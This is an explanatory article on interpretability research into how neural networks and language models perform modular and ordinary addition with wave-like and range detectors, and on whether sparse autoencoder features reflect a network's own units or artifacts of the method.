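Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. For a modulus *n*, the answer is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *n*. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks on this task and concluded that they all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory.

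Under the exact theorem, remainders can identify a number if the divisors share no factors. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, and the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and nine other numbers below 91. The second allows 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88, of which only 10 also meets the first.

This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors, but the networks learn to add with prime moduli too. Each neuron's response rises and falls in waves as an input number goes from 0 to *n* − 1. The number of complete waves is the neuron's *frequency*, and the position of the peaks is its *phase*. One network with a modulus of 59 had a group of neurons with frequency 15, whose waves peak about every 3.93 numbers.

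Take a neuron from such a group that promotes the answer 20 most strongly. It promotes 16 and 24 about 99% as strongly, and 12 and 28 about 98% as strongly. It has almost no effect on 21, and it suppresses 22 about as much as it promotes 20. The neuron therefore behaves almost like a detector of remainders after division by 4, but its pattern slowly drifts because the waves are slightly shorter than 4. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of roughly equivalent numbers an *approximate coset*. (A coset here is a set of numbers that all have exactly the same remainder.)

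The neuron's output weights are fixed, so it always promotes 20 and its near-equivalents, and the inputs determine only how strongly. To promote other answers at this frequency, the network needs neurons with the same frequency but different phases. Together, their outputs form a wave that peaks at the correct answer, much as the arrows in a population vector add up to a direction. McCracken and colleagues examined one group of 14 neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread phases. They found such an even spread only about half the time and don't know why.

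Earlier researchers described two circuits for modular addition, nicknamed the clock and the pizza. The clock adds the angles of the two inputs, while the pizza averages their positions on a circle. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of the same approximate method. As evidence, they replaced the neurons' learned responses with fitted waves, and the networks still got every answer right across a wide range of training settings.

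### How many frequencies are enough?

One frequency leaves several answers almost tied, so the network has to combine several. Suppose each frequency adds a wave of height 1 that peaks at the right answer. The table shows what happens with a modulus of 59 as we add frequencies one by one:

| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Highest wrong score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.99, for answers 4 away | 0.01 |
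| 15 and 7 | 2 | 1.93, for answers 8 away | 0.07 |
| 15, 7 and 25 | 3 | 1.90, for answers 16 away | 1.10 |
| 15, 7, 25 and 21 | 4 | 1.93, for answers 28 away | 2.07 |

The second frequency helps little because 15 is close to twice 7, so the two waves nearly line up again 8 numbers away. Trained networks tend not to have such pairs. In networks with a modulus of 91, for example, McCracken and colleagues found that frequency 14 was less common when frequency 7 was present.

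They also derived a number of frequencies that should be enough if the network picks them at random. Let *m* be the number of frequencies, δ the required gap as a fraction of the right answer's score, and ρ the required probability of achieving it. The condition is

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *n* = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 11.37 / 0.838, or about 13.6. So with 14 random frequencies, the right answer should lead by more than 7 points out of 14 with a probability of at least 90%.

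Fourteen frequencies are sufficient but not necessary. The four in the table meet the same standard, since their gap of 2.07 is more than half of 4. Training can select a set that does better than a random one, and earlier studies of similar small networks found only three to seven frequencies. The derivation also relies on approximations, one of which is poor for some of the waves, so 14 is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee.

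The formula is more useful for showing how the number of frequencies needed grows with the modulus *n*. The number depends on the logarithm of *n*, so a modulus 100 times as large needs only about 11 more frequencies under the same conditions. McCracken and colleagues also found logarithmic growth in trained networks, for moduli up to several thousand. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no learned input embedding use every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59.

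It is less clear whether networks tend to use exact remainders when the modulus allows them. With a modulus of 66, the trained networks used frequencies that correspond to exact cosets more often than others. But with a modulus of 91, every frequency was about equally common across 100,000 training runs.

### A rough path and an exact path

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model has to compute the size of a sum as well as its remainders. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found separate paths for these in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One path estimates the size of the sum. The other works out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, much like looking it up in a table.

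Suppose the rough path places 36 + 59 somewhere between 88 and 97. The exact path combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The rough path can be off by several units without causing a mistake, and the model doesn't need to carry a 1 from one column to the next.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a similar division in GPT-2-XL after training it further on sums. The model's scores for possible answers were built from waves of different lengths, which they call *Fourier features*. Long waves raise the scores of all the numbers near the answer. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers that have the same remainder as the answer when divided by the wave's period.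 Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer is usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

The researchers then removed either the long waves or the short ones (those with periods up to about 10) from the outputs of the attention layers, the neurons or both. The intact model got 99.7% of sums right. After filtering, its accuracy was:

| Filtered outputs | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
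|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Long waves from the neurons are clearly important. Short waves matter too, but removing them from both the attention layers and the neurons does far more damage than removing them from either alone, so each can partly compensate for the other. The mistakes also fit the two roles. Removing long waves from the neurons often made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right, while removing short waves from the attention layers made answers wrong by less than 6.

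Models whose internals Zhou and colleagues couldn't inspect make similar mistakes. Wrong sums from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from PaLM-2. This suggests that these models also determine the last digit separately from the sum's approximate size, but errors alone can't show which parts of the models are responsible.

Pre-training seems to supply the short waves. GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch reached 94.4% accuracy, but it showed none of these waves and was often off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2 small, reached only 54% from scratch. When the researchers gave it the number embeddings from a pre-trained model and trained the rest from scratch, it reached 100%.

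Some tasks need only the rough path. In *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Attention heads bring information about the starting year to the end of the sentence, and neurons in the last few layers raise the scores of later years. Broad detectors of size are good enough for most continuations. Precision matters only close to the starting year, where the model has to separate 31 from 33. A last-digit detector would help little, because 29 and 39 have the same last digit but only 39 is above 32.

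### Staggered detectors and different properties

Neural networks combine detectors in two ways to do arithmetic. Neurons with the same frequency but different phases are staggered detectors of one quantity, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1 or the boundary heads in Haiku. Comparing their outputs shows where the answer lies within one cycle. Range detectors with overlapping ranges are staggered in the same way, but they detect size.

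A range detector and a last-digit detector, by contrast, measure different properties of the answer. Each can be perfectly accurate and still leave many possible answers. More last-digit neurons would make the estimate of the last digit more reliable, but they wouldn't distinguish 85 from 95. That requires a detector of size or one with a longer period, much as the brain needs grid cells with several spacings.

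The theory of overlapping tuning curves can therefore explain how precisely one group of neurons determines the last digit or the rough size, but it would be misleading to apply it directly to all 200 neurons in a layer, as if they all sampled one quantity. How far the groups together narrow down the number depends on how many numbers share all of the properties they detect.

### Unordered rules or turning dials?

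Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons as an unordered collection of rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a more orderly mechanism, in which the model represents each number on a set of dials and adds two numbers by turning the dials.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a number's representation as four dials, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line for overall size. It calls this combination a generalised *helix*. To add 36 and 59, the model starts the 10-dial at 6 and turns it 9 steps, past 0 to 5. It also turns the 100-dial 59 steps from 36, to 95. The straight line is included partly because dials are poorly suited to comparing sizes. The paper's forum version notes that it isn't clear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone.

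Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, focusing on GPT-J. To test the helix, they took a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one, rebuilt from only the helix's nine coordinates. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the complete activation and 6.1 for the nine directions that capture the most variance. The helix's nine coordinates therefore carry most of what the model uses for addition. The helix did worse than the highest-variance directions on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it may not be the whole representation of a number.

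In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two numbers' helices to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The evidence is weakest for the addition itself. The researchers suspect that these neurons use the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

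The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to every tenth number fits both a rule about last digits and a wave with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. In a third account, models process each digit separately. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found distinct circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a number such as 347 as a single token.

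Answers that are off by a multiple of 10 don't show whether a model uses rules or dials. A model with good last-digit rules and weak range rules would make these errors, and so would a model with an accurate 10-dial and a poorly set 100-dial.

Better evidence would come from how the neurons fit together. If the model turns dials, neurons with the same period should write to the same plane in the residual stream. Each should also write in a direction that matches the sums it responds to, so that their combined output points to the right position on the dial. An unordered collection of rules would work without this arrangement. Researchers could also set all the dials to another number and check whether the model answers with that number, and they could look for neurons that multiply a wave from one input by a wave from the other, as the trigonometric identity requires.

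### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of this evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers began with questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a circle of 12 months. When the researchers patched the sum from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

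In layer 18, they found 28 neurons that write strongly to the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. These neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the plane for its own period, and the group's outputs add up to an arrow whose angle gives the sum's position in that cycle. McCracken and colleagues described this staggered arrangement in small networks, and here it appears in a general language model. Ablating all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

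The researchers chose these neurons for writing to the sum, so it isn't surprising that their outputs relate to it. But the selection didn't require the neurons to fall into groups by period, or their activity to match the direction in which they write. Both findings support the dials over an unordered collection of rules.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the activations so that the angles encoded a different sum, and the model's answers shifted accordingly for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. They had to make the signal ten times as strong as the model's own, which suggests that later layers also use information from elsewhere.

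They also found partial evidence for the multiplication step. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one sum mainly from the starting point and the other from the amount to add, which gives the kind of product the identity requires. But in ordinary addition, every neuron mixes both numbers in both sums, so it is harder to tell what the multiplication does.

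When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model sometimes favoured 114 as well as 14. The six periods of the detector groups all divide 100, so none of the groups can distinguish two numbers that are 100 apart. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for such questions because their sums are always small.

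The two accounts may partly describe different stages of the computation. Feucht and colleagues studied 28 neurons in the layer that computes the sum, whereas Nikankin and colleagues ranked thousands of neurons across the second half of the model, including the layers that turn a sum into a token. Orderly groups of neurons could compute the sum, and a looser collection of range and digit detectors could then help select the answer. To test this, researchers could check whether the neurons in later layers also write to shared planes in directions that match their phases.

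### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A rule that applies only to prompts such as "226 − 68 =" would be closer to memorisation than to arithmetic. To test for this, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They ranked the important neurons separately for each format and looked for neurons on all three lists.

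The lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, the shared neurons from lists of 100 to 500 per layer were enough for almost normal performance when the researchers ablated all other neurons in the later layers.

Naganna and colleagues then studied calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

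So the later layers can use the same neurons however the problem is written, and many failures probably arise because those neurons receive the wrong input. But the patched activity came from a run that had already found the answer, so the repair shows only that the shared neurons carry the answer in a form the failing run can use. Both explanations, the unordered rules and the dials, predict this.

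The labels for the shared neurons are less stable than their effects. Naganna and colleagues used the same matching procedure as Nikankin and colleagues and found that 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, on average across the four operations, and 53.9% did for addition. A neuron can have several labels, so a small change in its activity near the 60% threshold can add or remove a label. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the labels for any two formats, where 1 means identical.

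## Do the detectors belong to the network or to the method that finds them?

Neurons and attention heads are parts of a network whether or not anyone studies them. Each neuron applies its own threshold and each head divides its own attention, so the network's calculations depend on the boundaries between them. By contrast, the ten features that respond to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a type of sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to reproduce the model's activations with few features active at a time. That training can be enough to make the tool cut a smooth curve into overlapping pieces, which would look like a set of offset detectors even if the network had no such divisions.

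### How a circle becomes a ring of detectors

Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, where the point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. Features in a standard sparse autoencoder can't have negative activity, but the autoencoder can add a fixed offset to its output. Two features, one for each coordinate, can therefore reproduce the whole circle with activities of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ if the offset subtracts 1 from each coordinate.

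Training often includes a penalty on the features' total activity, which averages 2 in this solution. Four features, one for each end of both axes, have a lower total because they don't need the extra 1. Adding more features around the circle lowers it further. If neighbouring features are 2*h* radians apart, the cheapest exact solution uses the two features nearest each point, and its average total is tan(*h*)/*h*:

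| Features | Angle between neighbours | Average total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with an offset | 90° | 2.00 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Every row reproduces the circle perfectly, so the preference for many local features comes entirely from the penalty. Some sparse autoencoders instead limit how many features can be active at once, which has a similar effect. If only one can be active, a set of four features reproduces a point halfway between two of them with an error of 0.71, while a set of 24 keeps the error at any point to 0.13 or less.

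Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from such a circle. The features pointed in directions all around the circle, and each was active on one arc. As the number of features increased from 4 to 8 and then 24, the arcs became shorter and the loss (the error plus the penalty) fell slightly.

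### Can a common curve crowd out rare concepts?

Even a slight gain matters if the curve is common. Suppose 10% of inputs involve a certain curve, and one more feature on it would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.001. Averaged over all inputs, the gain is 0.0001. A feature for a concept that appears in one input in 100,000 might lower the loss on that input by 0.9, but its average gain is 0.000009. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss more by adding a feature to the common curve than by adding one for the rare concept, and researchers who look through its features will not find the rare concept.

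Michaud and colleagues worked out how this would affect large dictionaries. They assume that the *i*-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*¹⁺ᵅ, and that the loss on a concept covered by *n* features is proportional to 1/*n*ᵝ. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of features, *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as *N* to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only about 25 times as many concepts. One curve may be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common concept was a curve and the rest were simple directions, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

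Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the representation. On hollow spheres of six or more dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. But when Michaud and colleagues let the length of the vectors vary between 0.5 and 2, as it might if a concept could be weakly or strongly present, adding features stopped lowering the loss at about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

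A likely reason is that a feature needs a high threshold to respond only on a short arc, and a threshold that suits one length doesn't suit another. A feature that responds within 22.5 degrees of its own direction at length 1 would respond within about 62 degrees at length 2, and not at all at length 0.5.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case applies to real networks. If a dictionary covered one curve with very many features, neighbouring features would point in almost the same direction. They found few such pairs in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and in one dictionary they examined closely, the near-identical neighbours were never active. A dictionary for InceptionV1 had more of these pairs, but they could be duplicates.

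### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* names several ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In *capture*, a small group of features spans the whole curve, and the same features are active at every point, as in the two-feature solution for the circle. In *shattering*, each feature covers one stretch of the curve and is inactive elsewhere. In *dilution*, several redundant features are active at each point, the active group changes gradually along the curve, and no small group can reproduce the whole curve. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

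The researchers first tested these ideas on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They then trained autoencoders with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. To measure how well the features captured each shape, they selected about as many features as the shape had dimensions and checked how much of the shape those features could reproduce.

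The autoencoder captured shapes best when about 4 features could be active. With fewer, it shared features among unrelated shapes and split each shape across them. With many more, it diluted the shapes.

Even the best setting can't have captured most shapes completely. The shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, so reproducing four of them exactly takes 10 or 11 active features. In a separate analysis of which features were active together, the groups belonging to each shape stood out most clearly at limits of about 8 to 16 active features. The best setting therefore depends partly on the measure, and researchers studying a real network don't know how many shapes each activation contains.

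The same study then trained five types of sparse autoencoder, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined quantities such as temperature, age, dates and colour. Adding features to the selected group kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupied, a sign of dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Counting the features that respond to a quantity would therefore give a poor estimate of how many parts the model itself uses.

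The study also compared the autoencoders with one another. The directions of their features matched only weakly, and their activities on ordinary text didn't clearly match either. But on inputs from a single curve, their activities matched closely. The autoencoders had divided the curve differently but preserved its shape.

### Putting the pieces back together

If an autoencoder has cut up a curve, researchers can try to work out which features belong together by comparing when they are active. Features on the same curve tend either to be active together or to exclude one another. Comparing the features' directions works less well, because two features that capture a circle are at right angles, and features on distant stretches of a curve can also point in very different directions.

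*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* measures this with the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each feature *a* as *s*ₐ = 1 when active and −1 when silent, and gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *J*ₐᵦ *s*ₐ *s*ᵦ + Σ *h*ₐ *s*ₐ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The number *h*ₐ accounts for how often feature *a* is active overall. After adjusting for all the other features, the coupling *J*ₐᵦ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The adjustment matters because two features can be correlated just because each is correlated with a third.

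The couplings within a group are mostly positive in capture, mostly negative in shattering and mixed in dilution. The paper summarises a group by the average sign of its couplings, which runs from −1 to 1. In practice, shattering and dilution differ only by degree. Suppose eight features form a ring in which neighbours overlap and all other pairs exclude each other. If the 8 neighbouring pairs have positive couplings and the other 20 have negative ones, the average is −0.43, even though the ring is an orderly set of offset detectors.

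A small test on Llama-3.1-8B used the three features most closely linked to each of colours, weekdays and temperature. The couplings separated the nine features into the right groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is, but comparing the features' directions did not. Without labels, the method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But the paper calls regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the couplings.

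Regrouping is also harder when concepts tend to appear together. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested two other regrouping methods on 128 artificial shapes. On average, the best single feature for a shape reproduced 36% of its variation. The two methods raised this to 60% and 65% when the shapes appeared independently, but only to 41% and 59% when some tended to appear together. They had little success regrouping features from vision models, including when they used couplings like those in the Ising model.

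### Do different dictionaries make the same cuts?

Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar tuning curves for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the gradual widening at higher counts. If the division into features were arbitrary, a larger dictionary might have been expected to cut the character-count curve more finely. The researchers call the division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it.

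Some splitting did occur. Three features were all active between about 20 and 45 characters. One responded at every line width, another responded more strongly on wide lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of the line. The additional features distinguished the same counts in different contexts rather than covering shorter ranges of the count.

Features in general are less consistent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that features in a large dictionary often decompose into combinations of features from a smaller one. Features can also change when the dictionary stays the same size. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as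 reappearing if another run contained one that pointed in a similar direction. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The share of unstable features depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. When the autoencoder penalized total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, although the reconstruction was less accurate. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions.

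Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. This shows that dividing a shared space can cause instability, but not that it does in GPT-2. The unstable features' region in GPT-2 has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space, so it can't be a single curve.

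These results are compatible with the stable character-count features. A closed circle has no natural starting point, so an autoencoder can rotate a ring of eight features by any angle without changing its loss. Different runs could therefore produce different rings. But a character count does have a starting point, and low counts occur in every line while high counts occur only in long ones. Both facts could fix where the features divide the range of counts.

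The number of features could also be stable because adding more soon brings little benefit. On the circle, going from 4 features to 8 reduces the total activity by 17%, but going from 8 to 24 reduces it by only another 5%. At that point, a larger dictionary can do more by adding features for other things. Noise in the count also limits how useful narrower features would be, since probes of the model's early layers misjudge the count by about 5 characters.

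Even so, stability across sizes doesn't show that the model divides the count into ten parts. Every dictionary in the comparison came from the same kind of tool, which favors few active features and so could divide the count in the same way each time. Training several types of autoencoder on Haiku's character count, with different sizes and starting values, would test this more directly. The Llama and Haiku studies used different models, quantities and tools, and any of these differences could explain why one found dilution and the other a compact set of features.

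### A method that keeps the curve whole

Another way to test the cuts is to use a method that doesn't favor making them. A *block-sparse featurizer* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each unit is a block, a small group of directions that switch on or off together. The sparsity constraint applies to the number of active blocks, so activations can take any position within an active block. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied one to InceptionV1. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation, which Gorton's sparse autoencoder had divided among many features. Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of features is "an artifact of the featurizer".

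This argument is persuasive for the sparse autoencoder's features, but it doesn't extend to the ten curve neurons, whose separate weights produce their different preferred orientations. Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions, enough to hold the separate outputs of all ten neurons, so a block that covers every orientation could still contain distinct detectors.

As the orientation goes through a full turn, 59% of the variation in the block's output follows a wave with one cycle, 18% one with two cycles and 12% one with three. To check whether the method had created the faster waves, the researchers gave the block an artificial input containing only the one-cycle wave and random noise. The two faster waves then accounted for just 0.04% each. The faster waves in the curve therefore come from InceptionV1, even if the boundaries between the sparse autoencoder's features don't.

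Block-sparse featurizers can also split a curve. In tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram, the featurizers reproduced 77% of the variation in a typical artificial shape, whether or not the shapes tended to appear together. But some shapes were split between two blocks, and which shapes were split varied between training runs. In real vision models, most concepts were spread over several blocks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that rotating the coordinates inside a block changes neither its reconstruction nor its overall activity. The method can therefore identify the space that a curve occupies, but not a set of detectors within that space.

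### What counts as evidence of an ensemble?

Overlapping tuning curves among a sparse autoencoder's features are weak evidence that the detectors belong to the network, because the autoencoder can produce them from any smooth curve. Plausible labels and successful edits don't settle the question either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders in which either the features' directions or their patterns of activity were random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

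| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Features with overlapping tuning curves | The activations contain the quantity |
| Similar features in dictionaries of different sizes | The method makes the same cuts repeatedly |
| Neurons or heads with staggered responses | The network spreads the quantity over several of its own parts |
| Weights that account for the offsets | The staggering comes from the network's own computation |
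| A joint change to the parts that shifts the behaviour as predicted | The network uses their combined output |

The case for an ensemble is strongest when the last three kinds of evidence agree. Haiku's boundary heads nearly meet that standard. One layer contains three of them, regardless of how the activations are analysed, and their query and key matrices explain their offsets. But the interventions changed only the combined representation of characters remaining, not the heads themselves.

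We still lack evidence that later layers precisely combine the outputs of InceptionV1's curve neurons. The evidence is stronger for the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, because changing the angles they jointly encode changes the answer.

The ten character-count features might only be a useful description of Haiku's curve. To show that they are also separate parts of its computation, researchers would need to find later neurons or heads that respond to individual features in a way that position on the curve doesn't explain.

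## What happens when some of the detectors fail or are misled?

An ensemble can lose one of its detectors, or a single error can mislead all of them. The earlier row of Gaussian detectors shows how the consequences differ. Its eleven detectors are centred 10 units apart, from 0 to 100, with a width of 10 and independent noise of 0.1. When all eleven work, the best possible standard error is about 1.06 units.

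### Losing a detector

If the detector at 50 stops working and the readout excludes it, the estimate at a true value of 50 is as precise as before, because the lost tuning curve is flat at its peak. Precision falls most at true values of 40 and 60, where the lost curve was steepest. There the Fisher information falls from 0.88 to 0.52, and the standard error rises to about 1.39.

The same calculation works for larger failures:

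| Detectors that fail | Standard error at 50 | Standard error at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| 40 and 60 | 2.59 | 1.11 |
| 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 | about 21 | 3.7 |

Losing either the detector at 40 or the one at 60 alone would add 0.33 to the error at 50, but losing both adds 1.53. The two losses of information add up, but the error grows faster because it depends on one over the square root of the information that remains.

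The location of the failures matters more than their number. If the five detectors nearest to 50 fail, the ensemble can barely locate a value there, even though six detectors still work. Five failures at random places would leave about 55% of the information on average, which corresponds to an error of about 1.4.

These figures assume that the readout excludes a broken detector. A readout that isn't adjusted for the failure treats the missing output as a real zero. At a true value of 50, a zero from the detector at 50 is strong evidence against the right answer, and the closest-row rule returns about 43 or 57 even without noise. Ablating a neuron creates a similar problem, because the later layers keep the weights they learned while the neuron was working.

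### Shifting every detector

Suppose all the detectors work but share an upstream error, so each one responds to a true value of 50 as it would to 53. The readout returns 53, plus or minus the usual noise, and adding detectors only makes it return 53 more consistently.

If the error affects only one detector, the others reduce its effect on the estimate. When only the detector at 60 responds as if the value were 53, the estimate moves by about 1.2 units instead of 3, because that detector supplies roughly 40% of the information. The same error in the detector at 50 doesn't move the estimate at all.

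### Removing the neurons that do arithmetic

Nobody has published the equivalent experiment on a language model, which would remove one offset detector and measure the error at every value. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues silenced groups of heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B. Each group shared a condition, such as "the first number is even", and they compared 100 prompts that met the condition with 100 that didn't.

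On prompts that met the condition, the model still answered 66% correctly on average without the neurons, down from 95%. For most conditions, accuracy fell less on the other prompts, so the neurons matter most on prompts that match their labels.

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons for the partial loss. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their label, so they weren't contributing to all of the answers. Several other kinds of neuron also support each answer.

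The detectors for 226 − 68 show why the second reason doesn't always preserve the right answer. Each of the four detectors gives one point to every number that fits its condition, so 158 scores 4 and its closest rivals score 3. Without the detector for even results, 158 ties with 173, which is odd but fits the other three conditions. Without the range detector, 158 ties with 128, 188 and every other number that differs from it by a multiple of 30. A second range detector, for results between 130 and 160, would break either tie. Accuracy should therefore hold up best when the surviving neurons detect the same property as the lost ones, or happen to exclude the same rivals.

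In another experiment, the researchers silenced different neurons for each prompt, choosing those that best matched the conditions the prompt met. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, from 23,000 steps to the final 143,000. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

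This collapse resembles the loss of the five detectors nearest to 50. Choosing neurons by prompt removes most of the support for one answer, whereas removing one kind of neuron weakens the support for many answers. The comparison with randomly chosen neurons is not entirely fair, because many of them are nearly inactive on a given prompt and silencing them hardly disturbs the model. A stricter control would disturb the model as much as silencing the prompt-chosen neurons does, but in a way unrelated to the calculation.

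Naganna and colleagues ablated only the neurons that Llama-3 models share across symbols, code and word problems. They concluded that the later layers need these neurons to do arithmetic.

### When later parts compensate

Damage can also be smaller than expected because later parts of the network compensate for the removal, which researchers call *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top answer.

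After part of the model was ablated, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Late layers of neurons, which often lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. These responses restored about 70% of the lost score for ablations in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly silences parts during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the result.

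*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the damage that removing a head should do directly, minus the damage it actually does. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the model's prediction.

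Some of this compensation is a by-product of rescaling. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of that, and removing the head makes the other contributions 2% larger. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this a rough figure.

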